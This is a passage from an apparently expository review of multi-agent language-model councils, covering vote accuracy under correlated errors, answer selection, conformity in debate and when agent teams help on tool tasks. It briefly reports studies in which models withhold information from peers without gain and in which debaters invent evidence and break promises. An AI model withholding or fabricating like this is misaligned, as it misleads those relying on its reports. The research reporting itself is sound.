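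Yadav and colleagues conclude that several capable models withhold information even though they gain nothing by it. The evidence is stronger for o3 than for o3-mini, which answered 95 per cent of requests in the ordinary runs and did badly only when software issued the requests automatically. The large number of automatic requests may have caused part of that failure. The game also credits each agent with the revenue from its own tasks, which could encourage agents to compete in a way that a council with one joint answer would not. A small bonus for each truthful answer helped the models that had been withholding, and explicit instructions to request, send and submit helped those that had struggled with the task. A council would be safer if it made disclosure a required step, as in the fixed procedure that Li and colleagues tested.

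### What a vote gains from different errors

When the members all have the same facts, they can still correct one another if they go wrong on different questions. The simplest case is a majority vote among three members who are each right 70 per cent of the time and whose errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 · 0.7² · 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

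If three members each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 78.4 per cent of the time. With five such members it would be right 83.7 per cent of the time, and with more its accuracy would approach 100 per cent. This is the Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785. It also implies that voting lowers accuracy when each member is right less than half the time. If three members are each right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 35.2 per cent of the time.

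The gain from voting depends mostly on the members' errors being independent. Suppose that all three members give the same answer for the same reason on half of the questions, and answer independently on the other half. The vote is then right 0.5 · 70 + 0.5 · 78.4 = 74.2 per cent of the time, which is half the gain that full independence would give. If the members always share their errors, the vote is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single member, and the money spent on the other two is wasted.

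Statisticians express this loss as a number of effective votes. For each question, write 1 if a member is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let c be the average correlation between two members' lists. If one vote has variance v, the average of n votes has variance v(1 + (n − 1)c)/n, while the average of m independent votes has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Five votes with c = 0.5 give m = 5/3, the equivalent of about 1.7 independent votes. Adding members hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/c, which is 2 here. m describes how much noise the vote averages out, but it can't replace n in the jury calculation, which also depends on which questions the members get wrong together.

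Repeated answers from one model are an extreme case, for which *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97. With enough samples, a vote among them returns the answer the model gives most often to that question. This kind of voting, called self-consistency, can therefore remove the model's occasional slips but not its habitual mistakes.

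### How often different models make the same mistake

Buying models from different companies may not be enough to avoid this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the published answers of hundreds of models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

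Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. But accurate models also made mistakes that were more alike than those of weak models, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, because good models would agree on those questions and be marked wrong together. If the rest is real, using models from different companies will protect less against shared mistakes as models improve.

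Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how such overlap affects a vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer. The models' errors correlated at 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, or 9 / (1 + 8 · 0.391). A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. The real panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member 71.8 per cent. All nine models were wrong in 51 of 1,000 cases.

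On two further datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a developer would have to know in advance which judge is best, and the panel did about 4.5 points better than the average judge on the first dataset. Many of the sentences are ambiguous, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. Ambiguity can't explain all the shared errors, because Kohli found only 2.0 effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

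The overlap also appears on questions of fact and in forecasts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

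Some of these shared errors come from what the models read. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three models use evidence from a search to determine how real events had turned out. Combining their answers added about 1 point of accuracy, but would have added about 9 if their errors had been independent. When one model failed, the others often failed on the same question because the evidence was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. A council given a misleading brief has the same problem, whichever models it uses.

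### A different role or a different model

Despite this overlap, *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, finds that most debates don't even use different models. Developers more often run copies of one model and give each a different role. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) examined how much these roles change the reasoning. Three copies of Qwen2.5-14B acted as a methodical solver, a skeptical verifier and a concise expert on 100 school mathematics problems. A separate model turned each written explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning. On average, two explanations had a similarity of 0.888, where 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and the three together covered about 2.2 independent directions.

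Three explanations of the same sum are bound to be similar, so their similarity doesn't prove that the agents made the same mistakes. The researchers suspect that the measure partly reflects a shared topic rather than shared reasoning. They also tried giving more weight to agents whose explanations stood out. This scored three points above self-consistency in one run and level with it in the next, so it has no proven benefit.

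*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared the errors directly. One model played an advocate, a domain expert and a skeptic who checked whether evidence supported a claim. The advocate's and the expert's errors correlated at 0.86 overall. The skeptic's errors correlated less with the advocate's, at 0.52 overall and 0.29 on one of the harder datasets. Telling an agent to doubt can therefore change its errors, although the two similar members could still outvote it. Instructions to disagree can also do harm. When Li and colleagues told one of four agents to dissent in their hidden-profile tasks, GPT-4.1 groups improved from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash groups fell from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent.

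The table uses the correlations from these studies to calculate what a three-member vote would be worth. The tasks differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Members | Correlation of errors | Effective votes out of three |
|---|---|---|
| One model, repeated answers (*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*) | 0.53 to 0.97 | 1.5 to 1.0 |
| One model, three roles (*More Debate, Same Evidence*) | 0.67 on average | 1.3 |
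| Three companies' models, forecasts (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 on average | 1.2 |
| Nine models, judging sentences (Kohli) | 0.39 on average | 1.7 |

Different models don't guarantee more independence than different roles, but several experiments show that they can help. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks. When all the agents used the same model, none of the methods clearly beat a single step-by-step answer in more than a fifth of the cases. All five methods improved when each agent instead drew its model at random from a mixed set. This improvement doesn't show that debate among mixed models beats a vote.

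Chen, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?*, combined different models without having them discuss their answers. Their method, ModelSwitch, samples several answers from one model and stops if they all agree. Otherwise it samples another model and takes a weighted vote over all the answers. With a budget of 16 samples on a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash together reached 79.7 per cent, while the better of the two reached 75.3 per cent with a vote over its own answers. On MMLU-Pro, with 15 samples and a third model, ModelSwitch scored 63.2 per cent, a debate between different models 44 per cent and a mixture-of-agents 52.6 per cent. The models' different strengths helped most when no agent read another's answer, though these are models from 2024 and the budget counts samples rather than tokens.

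Other mixtures have gained little. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B, which lowered the correlation of their correctness by 0.175 but raised the accuracy of the vote by only 0.3 points. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), debates among different models of 7 to 8 billion parameters only occasionally beat the best team made of copies of one model. Unequal skill is one likely reason. If two models are each right 70 per cent of the time, the second can correct the first on at most 30 per cent of the questions. If one is right 80 per cent of the time and the other 60, the weaker model can correct the stronger on at most 20 per cent, and it is wrong more often. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) derives the general rule that, for a given average accuracy, each extra point of difference between two models' accuracies lowers the largest possible gain from choosing between them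 by half a point.

### Someone has to pick the better answer

A rescue also requires the council to recognise which of its members is right. Maryanskyy (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, calls this the selection bottleneck and describes it with a simple model. Let M be the average quality of a diverse team's answers, O the average quality of the best answer in each set, and s the skill of the selector, from 0 for a random choice to 1 for a perfect one. The expected quality of the chosen answer is

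Q = s · O + (1 − s) · M

Suppose that the alternative is several copies of the best model, with quality B, and that their answers are too alike for selection to matter. If B lies between M and O, the diverse team wins only when s exceeds

s* = (B − M) / (O − M)

If the best model scores B = 80, a random choice among the members' answers averages M = 70, and a perfect choice scores O = 90, the selector has to close more than half the gap between random and perfect choice for the council to beat its best model. With a weak selector, the same diversity makes the council do worse than that model alone, because the selector too often picks an answer worse than the best model's.

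Maryanskyy compared ways of combining answers from Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 42 tasks. When a panel of other models chose one of the three answers, the chosen answer beat a single-model baseline 81.0 per cent of the time. When the same panel chose among answers from three Claude Opus agents, the rate was 51.2 per cent, about even with the baseline. The mixed team's rate was 49.6 per cent when its three agents voted for the best answer themselves, and 17.9 per cent when a model blended their answers into a new text.

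The panel that chose the answers also graded them, which favoured selection. With two independent judges, selection still beat blending, but its win rate fell from 81.0 to 61.1 per cent while that of blending rose from 17.9 to 31.2. The poor result for blending also differs from the ACL study by Wunderlich and colleagues, where a mixture-of-agents did best. Their questions had one correct option, so a model combining several answers had a definite target, whereas a blend of open-ended texts can easily lose what made the best one good.

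In some settings, one model's answers are nearly interchangeable. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026), a model answered difficult science questions five times each, and in 88 per cent of the sets all five answers were the same. A perfect selector could have added only 3 points. The real selector, another language-model call, corrected 5 of the 18 cases in which the first answer was wrong and a later one right, but it replaced 15 correct first answers with wrong ones. When nearly all the answers are the same, even a fairly careful selector can do more harm than good.

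Using different models makes it more likely that a selector will have a correct answer to choose. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4 per cent of the time, although with so many models and only a few options, some of those answers must be lucky guesses. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) tested a selector that used other questions to estimate how reliable each of seven models was in each subject, then chose among their answers on that basis. It was right 96.2 per cent of the time, 7.6 points better than taking the most common answer but only 0.9 points better than always using the best model. Someone also has to supply enough questions with known answers to estimate each model's reliability. The chair doesn't need those estimates for the customer table. If one member claims that the approval is missing and two don't mention it, the chair can look in the approvals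 file.

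## When does discussion turn right answers into wrong ones?

A chair can pick the right answer only if a member still holds it when the discussion ends. In the customer-table council, a lone member that has noticed the missing approval may persuade the other two or give in to them. Lin and Hooi (2025) studied debates between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*. When only one model was right at the start, fewer than half of the debates ended with both agreeing on the right answer.

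### The accuracy above which a round does harm

Each round of discussion corrects some wrong members and misleads some right ones. Let p be the share of members who are right before the round, a the chance that a wrong member becomes right, and b the chance that a right member becomes wrong. The expected change in p is then

(1 − p)a − pb

The first term counts the corrected members and the second the misled ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the two cancel out at the threshold

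p* = a / (a + b)

A round of discussion helps a group that starts below p* and hurts one that starts above it. With a = 0.30 and b = 0.10, the threshold is 75 per cent. If 60 of 100 members are right, the round corrects 12 of the 40 wrong members and misleads 6 of the 60 right ones, so the group gains six points. If 90 are right, it corrects 3 and misleads 9, so the group loses six points. A wrong member is still three times as likely to switch as a right one, but right members now outnumber wrong ones nine to one.

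More rounds bring both groups closer to the 75 per cent threshold, but neither ever crosses it. In this example the distance shrinks by 40 per cent each round, so the first group goes from 60 to 66 to 69.6 per cent and the second from 90 to 84 to 80.4.

The formula makes the strong simplifying assumption that a and b stay the same however many peers are right. In the hidden-profile test with Llama 3.1 8B, when an agent and its four peers all named the same decoy, the agent abandoned it only 4.4 per cent of the time. When the messages were about other cases, the agent abandoned the decoy 63.0 per cent of the time. A wrong agent's chance of correcting itself can therefore be very small when all its peers are wrong too. A developer can measure a and b on questions with known answers, but the resulting threshold is a rough guide for groups like the one measured.

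### Why talk may leave the average where it was

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that debate alone should leave the average member's accuracy unchanged. They model an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. In every round, it reads the group's answers, including its own, and for each one adds one to the matching count.

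Suppose five agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right 60 per cent of the time. On average, three of their five answers will be right, and adding all five to each agent's counts gives 6 and 4, still 60 per cent. If four answers are right, every agent rises to 70 per cent, and if only two are, every agent falls to 50. Over many questions these gains and losses cancel out. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current one.

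The theorem assumes that the peers an agent reads are on average as likely to be right as the agent itself, which is reasonable for copies of one model. It also assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons behind them. Most of the argument depends on this second assumption, because debate is supposed to help by letting sound arguments win over more agents than bad ones. If they do, the agents' average chance of being right rises. Choi and colleagues accept this and looked for ways to give correct answers such an advantage.

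Their result seems to conflict with the threshold, which predicts losses for strong groups. The two models differ in how much a member's peers matter. Suppose a member sometimes copies a randomly chosen peer. A wrong member then becomes right with chance cp and a right member becomes wrong with chance c(1 − p), where c is how often members copy. The expected change is

(1 − p)·cp − p·c(1 − p) = 0

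at every starting accuracy. In a group that is 90 per cent right, the few wrong members meet almost only right peers, and this makes up for their small number.

A council can still lose accuracy when its average member does not, because discussion makes the members' answers more alike. If five independent members are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 68.3 per cent of the time. If discussion makes all five agree without changing their average accuracy, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time.

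Choi and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen2.5 7B and, separately, five of Llama 3.1 8B on seven benchmarks, which gives 14 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time and a vote among five answers 74.7 per cent. When the five agents debated before voting, their vote was right 71.5 per cent of the time after two rounds and 69.1 per cent after five. Debate beat the plain vote in six of the 14 pairs, mostly by small margins. Its worst result was in arithmetic, where Qwen scored 81.4 per cent alone and 99.0 per cent with a vote, but 76.0 per cent after two rounds of debate and 67.0 per cent after three. Because the score after three rounds was 14.4 points below that of a single answer, the debate must have done more there than cancel the benefit of voting.

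### Who gives way to whom

To see which members change their answers, Wynn and colleagues put GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B into groups of three, in ten combinations. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three tests, on common sense, general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics, then debated for two rounds. The researchers repeated the experiment five times and compared the group's vote before and after the debate.

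Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common sense. Many of the changes were only a point or two, within the margin of error. The largest drop was on MMLU, where a group of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0 to 28.0 per cent. But a group with one agent of each kind improved on the same test, from 57.8 to 63.4 per cent.

Most agents that started out wrong stayed wrong, and more agents switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent with the right answer was most likely to give it up when neither of the others shared it. Agents that had held out in the first round resisted less in the second. How easily agents gave way also depended on the model and the task. In school mathematics, the strongest and the weakest model both abandoned right answers far less often than Llama did.

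A count of switches doesn't prove that agents find bad arguments more convincing. In the 90 per cent group above, harmful switches outnumber helpful ones three to one because there are more right members to switch, even though each wrong member is more likely to switch. That doesn't explain the result for a group of three Mistral agents, whose vote on MMLU fell from 33.6 to 24.4 per cent. When only a third of the members are right at the start, the average member can get worse only if a right member is at least twice as likely to switch to a wrong answer as a wrong member is to switch to the right one.

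*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) reports very different results. Its agents solved puzzles in which every player is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. Each agent first assigned a role to every player. The agents then discussed one player at a time, and each could revise its assignment for that player. A vote on each player's role decided the final solution, and a stronger model such as GPT-5 broke ties.

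| Players in the puzzle | Group's solution fully right, before → after | Average agent's solution fully right, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% → 69.3% | 35.3% → 77.1% |
| 6 | 6.0% → 46.7% | 27.1% → 55.6% |
| 8 | 3.3% → 36.0% | 22.7% → 44.9% |

The group's low starting scores make debate look more helpful than it was. Voting separately on each player can combine several agents' assignments into a solution that none of them proposed, which is probably why the group starts out below its average member. The agents' own gains of 22 to 42 points avoid this problem, but they were also not compared with a single agent's gains on an equal budget. A single agent that reworked the puzzle player by player might have gained a lot too. The contrast with common-sense questions still makes sense, because an agent can check a proposed solution of a puzzle against every statement, which gives right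 answers an advantage. The agents also started far below any plausible threshold.

Wu and colleagues also measured how the majority affects an agent's answer. Agents that started a round in a correct majority were still right at the end over 97 per cent of the time. When in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4 per cent of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0 per cent, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6 per cent. These corrections were rare, yet they contributed more to the final accuracy than any other kind of change.

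The researchers had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate how sound each argument was. Agents that followed the well-rated arguments ended up right more than 90 per cent of the time, while most of those that didn't were right less than 55 per cent of the time. The comparison is partly circular, because a judge that can solve the puzzle will tend to rate arguments for the right answer highly. But it fits the other results. Weak agents seem to follow the majority because they can't tell which argument is better.

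### What debate can do under better rules

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, blame the rules of the debate. If each debater must persuade a judge, misleading claims help it as much as true ones. If the debaters must reach agreement, they gain from dropping an objection, even a correct one. In their own protocol, the researchers ask both debaters to help the judge by adding what the other missed and accepting what the other got right. Debaters must quote their evidence, which a program checks for exact matches, and say how their claims could be wrong. If their first answers agree, no debate takes place.

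The task was to find errors in another model's work, such as a mathematics problem it wrote that doesn't follow the instructions it was given. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over ten runs. Scores depend more on finding real errors than on avoiding false alarms. The same model serves as the first debater and the judge.

| Debaters | Better model alone | Assigned opposition | Seeking consensus | Collaborative |
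|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Collaborative debate gained two to three points when the partners were about equally good. When the partner was the much weaker Mistral Small, debate helped Llama but made GPT-4o-mini do worse than it did alone. Chen and colleagues also compared their protocol with voting to account for its token budget. At about 14,700 tokens, the protocol beat a vote among 14 answers from either of the stronger models. A vote that drew on both models levelled off at about 82, even with 28 calls.

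This is better evidence for discussion than most studies offer, but the gain is small compared with what was possible. Always siding with whichever debater was right would have removed 18 to 77 per cent of the better model's errors, depending on the pair and the task. The evidence outside error detection is weak. Two smaller models gained nothing on school mathematics. On a harder competition, they scored 20.0 per cent with collaborative debate and 13.3 per cent with a vote by the better model, a difference of two problems out of 30.

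### Which remedies protect a right answer

The simplest precaution is to have members answer independently before the discussion, as they did in the debates of Choi, Wynn, Wu and their colleagues. Members can evidently still give way later, and it is unclear how much protection independent answers give, because none of these experiments compared them with first answers written after reading a peer's. They do let the council save the votes from before the discussion, so that a chair can see who changed sides. Early disagreement also seems useful in itself. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, groups without a clear majority at the start ended with about 8.5 percentage points more of the roles right, after the researchers adjusted for puzzle difficulty and the agents' initial accuracy.

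Stating confidence could help a lone member who has good reason to be sure, provided that confident members are right more often. Lin and Hooi attached a confidence score from 0 to 100 to every answer. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 reached 80.5 per cent accuracy without the scores and 80.1 per cent with raw scores, which were based on the probability of the answer's words. The pair reached 83.5 per cent after the researchers calibrated the scores, using questions with known answers to bring them closer to the models' real accuracy. The raw scores became misleading during the debate. When the agents still disagreed after one round, the right one had the higher raw score in only 27 per cent of cases, compared with 58 per cent after calibration.

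Discussion produced only part of that gain. When agents disagreed, the system returned the more confident agent's answer if it had scores and chose at random if it didn't. But the individual agents' final answers also improved, so the scores affected the discussion too. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, however, showing confidence had no reliable effect. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter conformity more directly by promising agents a payoff for correct answers, but in many cases the agents abandoned more right answers.

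Assigning a member to disagree is risky, as the second score column in the table shows. Debaters in opposed roles invented evidence and overstated their claims. Lin and Hooi tested a similar design, in which one agent had to oppose the other's answer whether or not it agreed. This design did worse than ordinary debate in seven of eight comparisons, partly because the opposing agent argued for wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly. A developer who wants objections should ask members to look for faults and let them report that they found none.

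Another option is to change what members read. In *Hear Both Sides* (2026), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues had an extra model choose the answers that disagreed most with each other and with the majority, and passed only those on, word for word. They also showed members the last vote and a confidence score for each answer. Across four small models and six benchmarks, this method averaged 66.3 per cent, compared with 62.1 for ordinary debate and 63.3 for a vote. Adding only the confidence scores to ordinary debate changed its average by 0.1 points. The filter seems to have helped by keeping minority answers from being lost among repetitions of the majority's. However, the vote didn't have the same token budget as the filtered debate.

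Choi and colleagues took the opposite approach and protected the majority. In one version, an agent whose answer matched the last majority had to keep it. With Qwen, this raised average accuracy after two rounds from 73.3 to 76.3 per cent, just short of the plain vote's 76.9. An unrealistic version, which locked in every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, reached over 82 per cent. Discussion turns up right answers that the first vote misses, but the council needs some way to recognise them.

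An outside check can block harmful changes of answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds to the threshold model a checker that must approve every change. For the group that starts at 90 per cent right and normally loses six points, discussion raises accuracy if the checker approves all the helpful changes and blocks more than two thirds of the harmful ones. In the customer-table council, a member would have to produce the data owner's approval before withdrawing its objection.

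## Which tasks with tools gain from several agents?

In the experiments so far, the agents mostly answered questions, but an agent with tools takes many steps, and each step can affect what the agent should do next. To free up storage in the customer-table case, the first agent has to find the programs that use the table, check the backups, obtain the approval and only then run the deletion. A vote can pick the most common of several answers, but it can't merge the work of three agents that have each changed the database in a different way. Extra agents can still help if some parts of the job are independent of one another.

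### One agent against four kinds of group

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave the same tasks to single agents and to groups with four designs:

- separate agents: three agents work alone, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them
- coordinator: a lead agent divides the job among three sub-agents and checks what they return, for up to five rounds
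- debate: three agents discuss the task for three rounds and try to agree
- hybrid: a coordinator leads, and the sub-agents can also send one another some messages

Debate is a council, while the coordinator design is a team that divides the work. The researchers tested five designs on six benchmarks with nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and counted each combination of model, design and benchmark as one configuration. They ran four benchmarks with all nine models, which gave 180 configurations. They ran the other two with eight models, because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7 by then, which added 80. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study, with the same 260 configurations, as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

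The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change in the best and the worst group.

| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +80.8% (coordinator) | +57% (separate) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Facts scattered over many websites | 31.8% | +9.2% (debate) | −35% (separate) |
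| Workbench | Office work such as email and calendars | 62.9% | +5.6% (debate) | −11% (separate) |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | +1.7% (separate) | −19.2% (coordinator) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (separate) |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (separate) |

Relative changes can make small differences look large. The 9.2 per cent gain on BrowseComp-Plus is less than three percentage points, while the 80.8 per cent gain on Finance Agent is large, from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent of questions answered correctly. Across all benchmarks and group designs, the average change was −0.3 per cent.

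Every design had the same prompts and tools. Kim and colleagues say they also matched reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per task, but the groups seem to have used more overall. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, separate agents 11, and the hybrid 44. Judging by the study's figures for successes per 1,000 tokens, groups used 1.3 to 4.8 times as many tokens as the single agent. A single agent could also take at most 10 steps, while three sub-agents under a coordinator could take up to 45 in total. The groups' losses are more convincing because they happened despite this extra work, but the gain on Finance Agent is weaker evidence that groups do better at an equal budget.

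### Parallel and sequential work

Kim and colleagues use logs of individual runs to explain the difference between finance and planning. A single agent answering a question about a merger searched the news, then the company's official filings, then several other sources, none in much depth. Under a coordinator, one agent read the regulatory news, another read the filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. None had to wait for the others, and each could fill its context with material on its own part. The coordinator then combined their findings.

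In Minecraft, an agent makes a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A coordinator split this work among three agents, giving one the recipe, another the inventory and the third the crafting. Looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory, so the first two agents added only messages. Those messages used up budget that the third agent needed to keep track of the game.

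Dividing a sequence of steps among agents is risky even without a tight budget. Suppose a job has ten steps, each needs the result of the one before, and an agent completes each step correctly 98 per cent of the time. One agent finishes the job with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. If three agents share the steps, the work changes hands twice. If each handoff has a 90 per cent chance of passing on everything the next agent needs, the probability falls to 0.82 · 0.9 · 0.9, or about 66 per cent. Dividing the work doesn't save time either, because no agent can start before the previous one has finished.

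Coordination also becomes more expensive as a group grows. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns T to the number of agents n and got

T = 2.72 · (n + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, a group of three agents needs about 24 turns and a group of six about 69. The researchers conclude that with more than three or four agents, each agent has too little budget left to reason well. However, the formula is based on averages over a few designs. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

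In the customer-table job, sub-agents could do the background checks at the same time, but an agent has to get approval before deleting the table. A single agent that has all the reports is better placed to do both steps.

### The 45 per cent threshold

Groups also helped less on tasks that one agent already did well. Kim and colleagues describe this with a regression, a formula that predicts a system's success from properties of the model, the task and the group. Apart from a small term for duplicated work, the number of agents affects the prediction through

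a · (0.040 − 0.236 P)

where a grows with the number of agents, and P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The bracket is zero at P = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 per cent. Below that rate, adding agents raises the predicted score, and above it, adding agents lowers the score.

The formula can't place the threshold precisely. The 95 per cent interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even its sign is uncertain. The second number is no longer statistically significant once the researchers allow for similarity among results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105). The journal version calls single-agent success the most robust predictor of whether coordination helps. But the coefficient that passes the stricter test is the one for P alone. It is positive, which means that systems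 of every kind score higher on tasks that suit a single agent, and this is not evidence of a ceiling.

A comparison of individual models is more persuasive. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench provide 16 pairs of model and benchmark. In all nine pairs where the single agent succeeded less than 45 per cent of the time, at least one group of agents did better. In six of the seven pairs at or above 45 per cent, no group did. The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, which scored 65 per cent alone and 70 per cent in a debate. The 45 per cent threshold therefore gives the correct prediction for 15 of the 16 pairs, which is the 94 per cent that the journal version reports.

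The rule's success is probably partly due to chance. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, so one task changes it by five points. With four groups, there are also four chances for one to beat a weak single agent by accident. A single agent that gets lucky tends to score above the threshold and then be hard to beat. The two benchmarks were also in the regression data, so they are not an independent test of it. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

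A low success rate alone isn't a good reason to add agents. Single agents did about equally well on Finance Agent (34.9 per cent) and Terminal-Bench (34.4 per cent), yet a coordinator raised success by 80.8 per cent on Finance Agent and lowered it by 19.2 per cent on Terminal-Bench. The threshold is more useful for ruling out a group of agents than for choosing one, because when a single agent does badly, a developer still has to ask whether the work can be divided.

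The number of tools explains less than Kim and colleagues suggest. They argue that coordination hinders agents that have many tools. But most groups showed little change on Workbench, which has 16 tools, while the coordinator's loss on Terminal-Bench occurred with only two tools. The effect is also no longer statistically significant under the stricter test (p = 0.205).

### What "17.2 times" means

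Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that a coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. The numbers sound as if separate agents fail 17 times as often as a single one, but they fail only slightly more often. The study defines two measures of error amplification, and the simpler one compares failure rates:

A_task = E_group / E_single

Here E is the share of tasks that a system fails to complete. On average, separate agents completed 37.0 per cent of their tasks and single agents completed 46.6 per cent, so A_task = 63.0 / 53.4, or about 1.18. For the coordinator, A_task is 53.7 / 53.4, or about 1.01.

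The 17.2 and 4.4 come from the other measure, which the researchers estimate from the tokens in each run's logs. It is meant to show how much extra work coordination failures cause, with a single agent counted as 1. Debate scores 7.8 and the hybrid 5.1. The preprint gives no formula for this measure, so readers can't recalculate the values from its description. The values are also hard to interpret. In the study's classification of errors, separate agents have no coordination failures because they never coordinate, yet they have by far the highest amplification.

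The classification gives clearer evidence that checking helps. Context omission, where an agent overlooks something established earlier, had a rate of 24.1 per cent for separate agents, 11.2 for debate and 8.3 for the coordinator. Logical contradictions fell from 16.8 per cent for separate agents to 11.5 for debate and 9.1 for the coordinator. A coordinator that reads the results before combining them therefore seems to catch about half to two thirds of these errors. But more communication isn't always better. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicts over who does what, had a rate of 1.8 per cent under a coordinator and 12.4 per cent in the hybrid.

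In the regression, amplification on its own had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.658). It had a detectable effect only in combination with the single agent's success rate. The better a single agent did at a task, the more a group with high amplification lost, and this effect passes the stricter test (p = 0.030).

### Two agents in one program

People divide software work every day. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do the same, using 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task asks for two new features in the same program. In the paired condition, two agents each build one feature in their own copy of the code and can message each other at any time. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent builds both.

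Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents completed about 25 per cent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. Too few actions can hardly explain this, because each agent could take up to 100, giving a pair more in total than a single agent with the same limit, and raising the limit didn't help. The drop was largest on tasks of medium difficulty.

Messages reduced conflicts between the two sets of changes, but they barely affected how many tasks the pairs completed. Agents left questions unanswered, sent updates too late to help, and broke promises about what they would change. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reprints one such exchange in *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026). One agent warns that the two versions will conflict if its partner adds a certain section of code. The partner replies that it will add the complete section, and does so.

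The researchers chose features that touch the same code. In 77.3 per cent of the tasks, even the correct solutions written by people conflict when software merges them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about features in distant parts of a program, which two agents could build with hardly any contact. It does show how much agents can lose when the work looks parallel but the parts depend on each other.

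### The cost of having to talk

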